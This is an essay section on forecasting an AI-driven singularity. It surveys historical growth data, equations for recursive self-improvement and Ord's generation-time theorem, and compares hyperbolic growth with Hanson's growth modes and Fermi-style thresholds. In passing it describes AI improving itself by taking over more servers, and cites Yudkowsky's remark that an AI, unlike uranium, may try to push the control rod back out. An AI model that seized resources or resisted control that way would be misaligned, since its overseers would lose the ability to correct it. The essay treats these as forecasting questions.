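The researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that the case for hyperbolic growth relies too heavily on guesses about the distant past. For most of the last ten thousand years, nobody counted the world's population, let alone its output. The estimates are too rough to distinguish a smooth hyperbola from long periods of slow growth separated by a few accelerations, which is how Hanson models the same history. The difference matters for forecasting because only a hyperbola predicts further acceleration from the present size of the economy.

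The data sets are also less independent than they look. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) traces most of them to a single 1978 book by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Angus Maddison, whose estimates of past output economists use most, drew heavily on it for the period before 1500. Kremer took his population figures from 10,000 BC to 1900 from the same book, and DeLong built his million-year series of world output on Kremer's figures. Hyperbolic growth in the output data before 1500 therefore mostly reflects hyperbolic growth in the population data.

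Estimates of past population have also changed since 1960. For AD 1, the doomsday formula gives 95 million people, while Kremer's table gives 170 million. The formula fitted von Foerster's sources to within 7 per cent, so those sources must have had a much lower figure than Kremer's.

Kremer anticipated some of this. He argued that random errors work against his result, because an estimate that is too low makes the growth that follows look too high, and so makes small populations seem to grow fast. It would be worse if the people who compiled the figures had filled the gaps to match a theory. But McEvedy and Jones seem to have held a different theory from Kremer's, in which population grows in spurts after great inventions and then plateaus.

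Kremer's population table includes a long plateau. Population tripled between 1000 BC and 200 BC, growing by about 0.14 per cent a year, but grew by only about 0.01 per cent a year from AD 200 to 600, when there were more people than ever before. If these figures are roughly right, the feedback between population and technology stalled for centuries and then resumed. This counts against a smooth law, but it also means that the slowdown since the 1960s would not be the first. Roodman leaves open the possibility that two centuries of steady growth are a temporary deviation.

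Most of the historical observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of what Roodman's model predicts. If the model described the randomness of history correctly, only about a fifth of them would fall there. Roodman offers the clustering as evidence of a good fit, but it shows that the record is smoother than the model predicts. One likely reason is that scholars who reconstruct ancient populations from a few data points tend to draw smooth lines between them.

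The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity in modern economic data rather than ancient history. He asked how easily computing can replace other inputs. If businesses and consumers can substitute it freely for labour and ordinary goods, computing takes a growing share of the economy as it gets cheaper, and overall growth speeds up. If they cannot, spending shifts towards things that computers do not make cheaper, and the slow growth of those sectors limits growth overall. The two cases would produce different patterns in spending shares, investment and productivity, and Nordhaus concluded from the data that the singularity was not near. His data end before the present AI boom, so they can show whether the economy had begun to accelerate by then, but they cannot rule out that it will do so once machines take over the research that, in Kremer's model, only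 additional people could do.

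## Self-improving machines and growth to infinity in finite time

Hyperbolic population growth ended because extra output stopped producing extra people, but AI could restore the feedback. If computers can do research, a richer world can buy more of them even when families stay small, and their discoveries make the next computers cheaper. A company can also copy a trained program at little cost, while a human scientist takes decades to raise and educate.

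Parts of this loop already exist. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which the philosopher Toby Ord published in August 2026, lists AI systems that have found faster ways to multiply matrices, written code for their successors and run experiments to improve other AI systems. People still do much of the work, and the models in this section describe what might happen when they no longer need to.

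### Doublings that halve in length

Yudkowsky gave a simple example in an essay that Hanson quoted to the Extropians list in September 1998. Computing speed doubles every two years while humans do the research. Computers as capable as those humans then take over, and they also need two years of their own time for each doubling. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The machines now run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

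2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into those four years. The exact date when speed becomes infinite depends on when the researchers get the faster machines, which in the example happens only after each doubling is complete. If every small gain sped them up immediately, speed V would follow dV/dt = (ln 2 / 2)·V² and reach infinity after 2.9 years.

Hanson asked what sets the doubling time. If it depends on the thinking power of all humanity, it should have shortened as world population tripled since 1930. If it depends on the number of people in hardware research, it should have shortened as that field grew over half a century. It did not shorten. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant to illustrate positive feedback, and that nothing justified continuing the doublings forever. He still considered the example pessimistic, because it left out improvements in the quality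 of the machines' thinking.

### Solomonoff's model

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, had already put a similar idea into equations. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from the moment when machines can do the work of human computer scientists. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human part equal to 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, with a starting value of 1. R is the rate of spending on AI, scaled so that R = 1 would buy a machine workforce as large as the human one in a year at starting prices. Then

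dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

In the first equation, money and cheaper computing add artificial researchers. In the second, a larger community makes computing cheaper more quickly. Solomonoff set A at (ln 2)/4, or 0.173, so that computing power per dollar doubles every four years when c is 1, and every two years when c is 2. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives d²c/dt² = A·c·dc/dt, which integrates to

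dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the c² term, c reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive R. That date is the integral of dc / (A(c² − 1)/2 + R) from 1 to infinity. Solomonoff's own figures, which Sandberg repeats, are slightly too high:

| Spending rate R | Years to infinity, as Solomonoff printed them | Years to infinity, from the integral |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.00 |
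| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.38 |

Cutting spending a hundredfold lengthens the wait less than fivefold, because computing keeps getting cheaper in the meantime.

Solomonoff also attached dates to the model. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, and that ten thousand such machines would match the world's computer scientists. After forty years of falling prices, the ten thousand machines would cost about 100 million dollars in total, and spending ten million a year would make R equal to 0.1. Growth would then start in 2025 and reach infinity in 2036, provided the software is ready. He was much less sure about the software, and thought that a general theory of problem solving might take anywhere from one to fifty years.

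He did not expect anything to become infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations are breaking down, and he thought the weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, which had so far depended on a series of radically new technologies. He still thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. In his equation, with R at 0.1, the community takes 5.3 years to double and 9.8 years to grow tenfold, and it grows a hundredfold only six weeks before it becomes infinite. His more modest forecast therefore depends on the equation holding almost until that point.

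### A thin line between fast and infinite

The roboticist Hans Moravec tried to find out how strong the feedback must be. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), he first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor. If a constant number of people add knowledge at a steady pace without help from computers, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers produce all the knowledge, speed goes to infinity at a finite date.

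Moravec soon decided that the assumption was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and a larger stock of knowledge takes more computing to search. He tried weaker links between knowledge and speed, but most still led to infinity in finite time. Growth became exponential again only when speed was proportional to knowledge.

Four years later, Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked more closely at the boundary. After confirming that every feedback exponent above 1 leads to infinity, he tried feedback weaker than any such power:

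dX/dt = X(1 + log X), with the solution X = exp(e^t − 1)

dX/dt = X(1 + log² X), with the solution X = exp(tan t)

The first solution is a double exponential and stays finite at all times. The second, whose equation differs only in squaring the logarithm, reaches infinity at t = π/2, about 1.57.

Early data could easily mislead someone trying to tell these two curves apart. Both start at 1 with the same growth rate. At t = 1, the double exponential has reached 5.6 and the other curve 4.7, and the double exponential stays ahead until both have grown about eightfold. By t = 1.5, the double exponential has reached 33, while the other curve has passed 1.3 million.

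Kurzweil discussed these equations with Moravec and Vinge. In a passage that Sandberg quotes, he said he found it hard to justify an exponent above 1 on theoretical grounds. He argued that the internet's value to each user grows with the logarithm of the number of users, so doubling the users does not double that value. The total value for n users is then n·log n, and feedback of that strength produces double exponential growth. As in the appendix to his 2005 book, he tentatively ruled out anything faster because it would lead to infinite information.

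The network argument is about how much users gain from a network, which may not match how fast researchers make discoveries. Its conclusion also depends on the exact form of the logarithmic term, since squaring the logarithm makes growth reach infinity in finite time again.

### Do harder problems cancel the gain?

In his comments on Vinge, Hanson raised the more practical objection that engineers make the easiest improvements first. If an engineer could repeatedly make itself 1 per cent smarter, with the first step taking a month and the task never getting harder, each step would be slightly shorter than the last and infinitely many steps would take 101 months. But if each step is 1 per cent harder than the one before, every step takes a month and growth is only exponential. If each is 2 per cent harder, growth slows down. As evidence, Hanson pointed out that computer tools had made engineers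 more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law.

The research equation that Kremer borrowed from Charles Jones makes it possible to compare the two effects:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, while β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers grows steadily, each doubling of it brings λ/β doublings of technology.

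Now let AI do the research, and let A be the efficiency of its software. The number of artificial researchers is then L = C·A, where C is the available computing power, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many of them on the same chips. Substituting this into the equation gives a feedback exponent of

φ = 1 + λ − β

Growth reaches infinity if λ is greater than β, that is, if doubling research input more than doubles efficiency. Ord points out that this is strictly an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, since the number of researchers grows but they don't become cleverer. Solomonoff thought λ might exceed 1 for machines, because the parts of one large machine can share their work far more fully than separate people can.

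An explosion can therefore happen even if ideas get harder to find. The philosopher David Thorstad uses the history of computer chips to argue the opposite in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He cites an economic review which found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Transistor counts kept doubling every two years only because the industry put in ever more people and money. Hanson found no acceleration because the effort and the difficulty rose together.

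The same figures also imply high returns to research effort. Effort grew eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings, while transistor counts doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, so each doubling of effort produced roughly five doublings of output. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) reports the same figure for computing power per dollar. If the research workforce had grown in proportion to transistor counts, it would have grown about two-million-fold, and under Jones's equation progress would have accelerated sharply.

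The returns are lower and less certain for software. The usual method compares the growth of research effort with the fall in the computing power needed for a given result. Using this method, the research group Epoch AI estimated between 0.8 and 3.5 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research input, depending on the field. In 2025 Davidson and Houlden also allowed for other kinds of progress and estimated 1.2 doublings, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Davidson and colleagues conclude that software alone has about a 50 per cent chance of sustaining accelerating progress once AI does all the research.

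The range matters greatly. The table assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much work (λ = 1), that gains feed back immediately, and that the first doubling takes three months.

| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of input | Length of the second doubling | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8.5 months | Never |
| 1.2 | 2.7 months | 27 months |
| 3.6 | 1.8 months | 8 months |

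All these estimates come from a limited period of history. Thorstad makes this criticism of the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that greater intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's evidence was the difference between what Alan Turing and an average person could design. Thorstad points out that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, and that it cannot show that returns will stay high as intelligence rises by many orders of magnitude.

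Ord agrees that returns measured over a finite period cannot confirm that an explosion will happen, but adds that they cannot rule one out either. Thorstad's criticism shows that growth to superintelligence is unproven, but it does not support his stronger claim that it should be uncontroversial that the singularity hypothesis is false.

### The time for one round of improvement

In the equations above, every gain speeds up research immediately, but real AI development proceeds in rounds. Researchers have to design a system, train it and put it to work before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can reach infinity.

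If rounds of self-improvement never get shorter than some minimum, only a finite number fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so the total stays finite. For example, if X starts at 1 and follows dX/dt = 0.05X², it reaches infinity in year 20. If each gain instead takes effect only at the end of a one-year round, X is about 9.6 in year 20. It still grows explosively, passing 1,000 in year 25 and a billion in year 27.

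According to Ord's theorem, growth in rounds reaches infinity in finite time only if the lengths of the rounds have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum. Yudkowsky's example meets both conditions, since each round takes half as long as the last and doubles computing speed.

Large gains per round cannot produce infinite growth in finite time if the rounds shorten too slowly. In Ord's process from the first section, each round multiplies capability A by 2^A, and the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on. Capability outgrows any exponential but stays finite at any given time. If the nth round instead lasts 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability, capability reaches infinity in finite time, even though the first million rounds add only about 14 in total.

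Accelerating growth is weak evidence of an approaching infinity. Ord describes a capability that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the pattern continued, the capability would grow as e^(0.05t²), which is faster than any exponential but finite at every date. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

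### Training runs, chips and factories

Davidson and colleagues divide the feedback into three loops. They give rough odds of acceleration that don't account for obstacles such as regulation and war. "Room for growth" means how far each loop could raise computing power, adjusted for software efficiency, before physical limits stop it.

| Loop | What AI takes over | Main delays | Chance of acceleration from this loop alone | Room for growth |
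|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research on algorithms, data and training | About three months to train a leading model | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Research by chip designers and manufacturers | Months to adapt factories, then many months to print a stock of chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Building and running the factories | Years to build a factory | 80% | 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

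They put the chance at 75 per cent for the first two loops together and 90 per cent for all three. The software loop will probably start first, because AI companies can observe their own researchers at work and can test most ideas on a computer, while hardware researchers have to run physical experiments.

Some rounds of self-improvement are much shorter than a training run. An AI system can take only seconds to rewrite its scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions. Ord expects such quick rounds to stop yielding improvements soon if the model itself stays the same. At the other extreme, he estimates that designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades.

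Davidson and colleagues expect AI to shorten many of these delays. They consider it conceivable that software-adjusted computing power could eventually double about every day, roughly a hundred times as fast as in recent years. For chip production, they cite fruit flies, whose population, brains included, can double in about a day. They concede that a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary software and that flexible chips might take longer to make. By Ord's theorem, though, any minimum, even one as short as a day, rules out growth to infinity in finite time.

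For software that gains 1.2 doublings per doubling of input and can improve a trillionfold, the delay could stretch the full improvement from 27 months to four years. The shorter time assumes that every gain feeds back at once and that the first doubling takes three months, in which case the last takes about a day. The longer time assumes that improvement comes in three-month rounds, the first of which doubles efficiency, so that the same growth law requires 16 rounds.

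### Bottlenecks and limits

AI systems that do research need computing power both to think and to run experiments. Partly for this reason, Davidson and colleagues consider a takeoff within days very unlikely, and they report that takeoff lasts months in one existing model even under very aggressive assumptions. More efficient software allows more thinking on the same chips, which is how Jones's equation can give an explosion with C held constant. But experiments that need large training runs are still limited by the available chips.

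Thorstad illustrates the general point with an algorithm in which only nine tenths of the work can be sped up. However fast that part becomes, the whole runs at most ten times faster. Davidson and colleagues reply that companies will automate the quick steps first, and that the resulting AI will help to shorten the slow ones. This makes a permanent bottleneck less likely, although no one can know in advance that every slow step can be shortened. A tenfold limit would still allow very fast progress. Ord notes that a tenfold speed-up means a decade of progress every year, even if the growth curve keeps its old shape.

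Physical limits rule out infinite growth but still allow a great deal of growth. Thorstad observes that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chips of the present kind could improve about a hundredfold, and that a millionfold gain would approach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that ordinary computation must use. In a 1999 mailing-list exchange, Billy Brown argued that making computers faster is more like making factories more efficient than making aeroplanes faster, because engineers have many ways around any one obstacle.

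The software limit is the least certain. Davidson and colleagues suppose that the first AI to match top human experts will need about 100,000 times as much computation to train as a human brain uses in learning. They guess that software could become ten million times more efficient than the brain, and multiply the two figures to get the trillionfold total. Thorstad doubts that so much room for improvement is left, since computer scientists have long worked on search methods and neural networks. Ord adds that an explosion could stop far below any physical limit, for example because the machines lack data about some kinds of work.

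Felten argued that exponential gains in computing power bring only linear gains in chess performance. Thorstad's last objection extends this point to Go, weather forecasting and other fields, and he challenged defenders of the singularity to name a measure of performance that improves exponentially. METR's task horizon has since improved exponentially, but Ord warns that even an infinite task horizon would show only perfect reliability on the kinds of task METR uses. If Thorstad is right about ability in general, a trillionfold gain in efficiency would change the world much less than one might expect from its size.

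### The horizon during a finite burst

A finite burst first shortens a forecaster's horizon and then lengthens it. In the earlier example of a trillionfold rise in software efficiency, a forecaster might be able to see ahead only until efficiency has grown another 1,024-fold. If gains feed back at once, that horizon is 19 months at the start and shrinks in proportion to the time left, down to about 18 days. Once efficiency is within a factor of 1,024 of its ceiling, the model no longer limits how far ahead the forecaster can see. With three-month rounds, the horizon shrinks only from two years to nine months before it lengthens again.

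The period after the burst may be calm and easy to predict for the people living in it, but no one can foresee it when the burst begins. It is at most four years away at that point, but a trillionfold change comes first. What the period is like would also depend on where the growth stopped, which no one can tell from the early part of the curve.

Forecasters may be able to see past a smaller burst. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, the software loop slows down after roughly a thousandfold gain, and the chip loops take over later, slowly at first. A forecaster with a foresight factor of 1,024 could barely foresee what comes after the software burst. In a faster scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months and shortens the delays in making chips, so the next burst begins before the first has noticeably slowed.

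Solomonoff hoped that the machines would help with forecasting too. A scientific community a hundred times as large might produce a century's worth of inventions in a year, but it would also have better models of society and more computing power to run them. He warned that forecasting would still have limits, because people may react to a published forecast in ways that make it false. For some questions, there may be no forecast that stays correct once everyone has read it.

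## Jumps, thresholds and changes of growth rate

Even a very fast feedback loop is not strictly a discontinuity, although AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* points out that it may look much like one from a human perspective. Other mechanisms called discontinuities differ in what jumps, which may be the level of technology, its growth rate, the outcome of a process whose causes change smoothly, or only observers' impression of progress.

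### A jump in level

Suppose a technology doubles in power every two years, until someone finds a method that multiplies its power by 32 overnight. The growth rate is the same before and after the jump. Since a 32-fold gain is five doublings, the technology will reach every later level of power ten years earlier than it would have on the old trend.

Earlier data show the trend before the jump and, if similar jumps have happened, how often they came and how large they were. But the data cannot reveal a method that nobody has thought of, so the horizon lies at the jump unless the forecaster knows it is coming. A forecaster who can see through ten doublings normally sees 20 years ahead. If this forecaster knows the date and size of a jump equal to five doublings, only five remain for ordinary growth, so in the last ten years before the jump the forecaster sees only ten years ahead.

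The LessWrong post *how far can ai jump* accepts that human-level AI would be a large advance on existing technology, but argues that this does not make it likely to arrive in a single jump. Inventing it tomorrow would be such a jump, which is a reason to expect that nobody will invent it that soon.

The size of a jump also depends on what one measures. The transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, dates from 2017. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that researchers can draw graphs on which the transformer was no great advance over its competitors. The transformer nevertheless made AI far more useful.

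### Hanson's growth modes

The best-known model of jumps in the growth rate comes from Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which divides economic history into a few long periods of steady exponential growth. Hanson started from DeLong's estimates of world output and replaced the oldest population figures behind them with newer ones, based partly on genetic evidence. This gave him 54 data points covering two million years.

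He first added several exponentials together. A fast-growing term that starts out tiny makes no difference for a long time and then overtakes the rest. Four terms fitted the data with an average error of 1.8 per cent, but one of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no obvious period of history. It seemed to be there only to make the transition to industry gradual enough. Hanson therefore tried a more flexible way of combining the outputs x and y of two modes:

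(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is the ordinary sum. When a is large, growth switches abruptly to whichever mode is bigger, and when a is small and positive, the modes blend slowly. Three modes were now enough, with an average error of 1.7 per cent and the same number of adjustable parameters as before.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Growth in output it brought | Time for ten doublings |
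|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 480-fold | 2.2 million years |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | About 190-fold | 9,090 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | More than 590-fold by 2000 | 63 years |

The odd-looking date of 2020 for industry results from how slowly the model blends industry with farming. The best value of a was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and only 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Hanson's explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied farmers with better tools.

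These values also determine how long each transition takes. In the fitted model, the growth rate is a weighted average of the old mode's rate and the new one's. The weight on the new rate rises from 10 to 90 per cent in about 2,400 years for farming and about 430 years for industry. The industrial transition is quick relative to the previous doubling time of 909 years, but people living through it would hardly experience a change lasting from around 1800 to around 2230 as a jump. The transition may be this slow partly because the model adds up countries that industrialised at different times.

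A single hyperbola fitted much worse, with an average error of 10 per cent, and reached infinity in 2004. On a hyperbola the growth rate must rise whenever output does, but in Hanson's data it stays roughly level for long stretches and then jumps. A hyperbola also requires very rapid growth just before output becomes infinite. If φ is 2, output grows by 25 per cent a year when four years remain, several times faster than the world economy grew in 2000.

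However, the gap between the errors exaggerates the advantage of growth modes. Hanson's preferred model has eight adjustable parameters (a level and a rate for each of its three modes, plus two values of a), while a hyperbola has two or three. The extra parameters would probably make it fit better even if history had no modes.

Predicting later data is a harder test of a model than fitting known data. With only data up to 1900, the sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. The three-mode model, which Hanson prefers, predicted 22-fold growth. Its doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, was almost exactly right, but it dated the transition to 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that such models estimate growth rates more reliably than dates.

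The three-mode model also fits the years since he wrote poorly. It places the world in the middle of a transition, so growth should still be speeding up, and output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019. Output roughly doubled, although the usual figures measure it somewhat differently from DeLong's.

The dates of the breaks in history also depend on the growth law assumed between them. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that productivity (the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain) rises by a fixed amount each year rather than a fixed percentage, and that this amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report that professional forecasts follow the same pattern. If they are right, growth between breaks is slower than exponential, and forecasters can predict further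 ahead each year until the next break.

### What a further mode would look like

Hanson calculated that if the economy changed mode again, and growth sped up by the same factor as in one of the last three changes, output would double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. One of those three factors comes from comparing the growth of hunters' output with the earlier growth of animal brains, which are different quantities.

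Hanson called this a "remarkably precise estimate", but the precision depends on the choice of model. The sum of four exponentials, which fits nearly as well, gives doubling times from about two and a half weeks to four years. Hanson first announced the idea in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), where he gave a range from one month to four years.

He also simulated a change to a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, with the same slow blending as in the industrial transition. In his example, the new mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4 per cent of its former value in 2040 and by 6 per cent in 2041. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BC and 2040. Anyone who watched only total output would have at most a few years' notice.

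Data on small sectors could give an earlier warning. In Hanson's interpretation, a new growth mode exists on a small scale, growing at its own fast rate, long before it affects the total. For example, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. He suggested computer hardware, which had doubled every year or two for decades, as a similar sign today. But he adds that fast-growing sectors almost always slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them, so a forecaster who treated each one as the next mode would raise many false alarms.

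A faster growth mode gives less warning before it overtakes the rest of the economy. A sector that makes up a millionth of the economy needs about 20 doublings to match the rest. That takes 18,000 years at the growth rate of farming, 126 years at the growth rate of industry, and 46 weeks if the sector doubles every 2.3 weeks.

In this model, the predictive horizon is usually the next change of mode. A forecaster with a foresight factor of 1,024 can predict across ten doublings, but hunting lasted only about nine doublings and farming between seven and eight. At the start of either period, the trend would have ended before the forecaster's apparent horizon. After a change to a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, the same forecaster could predict 23 weeks ahead.

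Past modes are little help in dating the next change. Hanson assumed that the industrial mode brings as much growth as an earlier one and got dates of 1976, 1996 and 2072, two of which had already passed. A different way of counting growth gave 2067, 2075 and 2120. Modes may change because a faster one cannot start until the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology. The change would then come at a fixed level, which makes it an absolute horizon, but nobody knows that level beforehand.

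### A threshold in a smooth quantity

A small, smooth change in a cause can also produce an enormous change in the result. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrates this with a nuclear chain reaction. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. Let k be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. For self-improving AI, k would be the average number of similar-sized improvements that each improvement makes possible.

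If k is constant, one improvement leads to k more, those lead to k² more, and so on. For k below 1, the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

The total is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. It grows without limit when k is 1 or more, but if k stays constant above 1 and every round takes equally long, growth is eventually only exponential.

Only the final outcome changes abruptly as k passes 1, and it is hard to predict from early results. The first ten rounds produce 9.6 improvements in total if k is 0.99 and 10.5 if k is 1.01. After 100 rounds the totals are 63 and 170, and after 1,000 they are 100 and about two million. A forecaster who knows only that k lies between 0.97 and 1.01 can predict that the total will eventually exceed 33, but cannot give an upper limit.

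Raising k above 1 does not guarantee an explosion, because k may not stay constant. If k starts at 1.10 and falls by 0.01 each round as improvements get harder to find, the number of new improvements per round rises by only 70 per cent before it starts to decline.

Enrico Fermi's team built the first self-sustaining reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago, in 1942. They pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in steps, and after each step the neutron level rose and settled at a new value. After the last step, k, the average number of new fissions caused by each fission, reached 1.0006. The neutron level then doubled every two minutes until they shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

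The doubling took that long only because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out with a delay. Without them, k was 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. So k determines whether the reaction runs away, and the generation time determines how fast. Yudkowsky's fastest scenario for AI also depends on short rounds of improvement, since the AI becomes more capable by rewriting its own software or taking over more servers instead of waiting for new chip factories.

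Yudkowsky stresses that Fermi could predict what the pile would do because he understood neutrons and uranium. If Fermi had only extrapolated the graph of the neutron level, the experiment could have ended in disaster. The earlier data were still useful to someone with the right theory. Below the threshold, the neutron level settles at a value proportional to 1/(1 − k), so a tenfold rise in that value shows that the gap between k and 1 has shrunk to a tenth of its previous size. Nobody has a comparable theory of how improvements in AI lead to further ones. Yudkowsky adds that he does not mean to argue by analogy, and that uranium, unlike an AI, does not try to push the rod back out.

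*If Anyone Builds It* suggests that human intelligence crossed a threshold of this kind. Human brains have the same main parts as chimpanzee brains and are three or four times as large. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet only humans went to the moon. In *cascades cycles insight*, Yudkowsky guesses that understanding others led to better understanding of oneself, which led to language, politics and competition in wit. He acknowledges that fossils reveal little about what happened in what order.

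If a threshold exists for AI, the horizon lies there, but its position on any measured trend is unknown, and a regular rise in METR's task horizon would not reveal it. The threshold for AI might also be entirely different from the human one, since AI systems have had some knowledge of language and science from the start but may lack abilities that early humans had, such as good long-term memory. In a passage that a commenter quotes under *hard takeoff*, Yudkowsky once expected a discontinuity at the point where an AI understands AI theory as human researchers do.

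### Smooth progress through a narrow range

Sandberg uses "linear takeover" for the case from the first section in which steadily improving machines pass through the narrow human range within a few years. If machine intelligence is Y = a + bt and people's impression of it grows as e^Y, steady progress will seem negligible for years and then explosive.

Earlier data could reveal everything here, provided that someone has a scale that works below the human level. The machines reach any given level H at t = (H − a)/b, a fixed date that will surprise only those who rely on impressions. The difficult part is finding the right scale in advance. When AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it shocked much of the world. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that researchers can plot steady improvement in the years before, but only after the fact. A graph drawn afterwards does not show that anyone could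 have known beforehand which curve to follow.

A takeover can also have real, sudden effects. Sandberg describes an economic model by Hanson in which computers at first only help human workers, because machines that could replace them cost too much. Once the price falls far enough, employers start to replace people. This transition could take just a few years, after which the economy would double in months.

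Suppose that a machine able to do any job costs 1,024 times as much as the best-paid worker, that its price halves every two years, and that the best-paid workers earn four times as much as the worst-paid. The machines replace nobody for the first 20 years, then become cheaper than every worker over the next four. The price falls at the same rate throughout, and anyone who tracks it against wages could predict both dates.

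### A new level of organisation

Some writers think of the singularity as a new kind of organisation rather than a change in any quantity. In a metasystem transition, a concept from the cyberneticist Valentin Turchin, separate systems combine into a larger one with a new level of control above them. Single cells formed animals and plants in this way, and animals formed societies. According to Sandberg, the new level of control at first does little more than coordinate the parts, but later the parts specialise and come to depend on the whole. On this view, humanity might become part of a single larger organism.

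The discontinuity is a change in the kind of agent that acts, which may not show up in data on the agent's parts. A biologist who correctly predicted the number of cells on Earth could still fail to predict that some of them would form an eye. The prediction horizon therefore depends on what is being forecast. Forecasts about the parts may stay accurate after the transition even though there is no earlier trend from which to extrapolate the behaviour of the whole.

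Sandberg points out that the idea remains undefined without a detailed model of the parts. Past transitions could supply some evidence, for example on whether similar starting conditions lead to similar forms of organisation. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen offers a more quantitative version and compares it to a population model with the same feedback between people and technology as Kremer's:

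dN/dt = a(bT − N)N and dT/dt = cNT

Here N is population, T is technology, and a, b and c are constants. These equations produce a hyperbola, so a new level of organisation could emerge from smooth growth. But they do not describe that organisation or indicate when it appears.

### Who sets the date?

In his 1998 comment on Vinge's idea, Yudkowsky wrote, "The Singularity is when we make it." In his view, the chance of a singularity depended on what people built and ran rather than on the date. He had T-shirts printed with "Singularity 2005", and explained that the year was a target rather than a prediction. He said he would have given a 5 per cent chance of a singularity when the computer scientist Douglas Lenat ran EURISKO, an early program that could revise its own rules of thumb.

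Kurzweil's date of 2045, by contrast, comes from extending a trend in computing power to a chosen level. That trend also results from decisions, but so many people make them that one person's choice hardly affects the date. At a threshold, one team's choice can be decisive. Fermi chose when his pile would become self-sustaining, although physics determined the size it had to reach. He had calculated that this would happen between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. His team kept absorbing rods in place while they added layer 57, and he ordered the final rod withdrawal at 3:25 p.m. on 2 December.

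Fermi could choose when to cross the threshold because he knew where it was. AI developers who don't know where theirs is can choose only how fast to approach it. Suppose it lies somewhere within the next ten doublings of model size, with equal odds for each. Models grew about a thousandfold, or ten doublings, in the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, if the unofficial figure that If Anyone Builds It gives for GPT-4 is correct. At that pace, developers should expect to cross the threshold in two years. At one doubling every two years they should expect to cross it in ten, and if model size stops growing, they will not cross this threshold. The risk per doubling also rises as they approach it, from 10 per cent for the first to 20 per cent for the sixth if the first five are safe.

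The other mechanisms differ in who can control their timing. Whoever discovers a method that multiplies ability can hold it back, but only until someone else finds it. Nobody chose the date of the change to farming, and if a new growth mode needs an economy of a certain size, its date would not move much unless growth changed across the whole economy. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions both limits on how much AI capability may rise per month and compulsory pauses at set levels of capability. A monthly limit would delay a linear takeover by slowing progress. A pause is more useful near a suspected threshold, because it gives people time to look for signs of one before going further.

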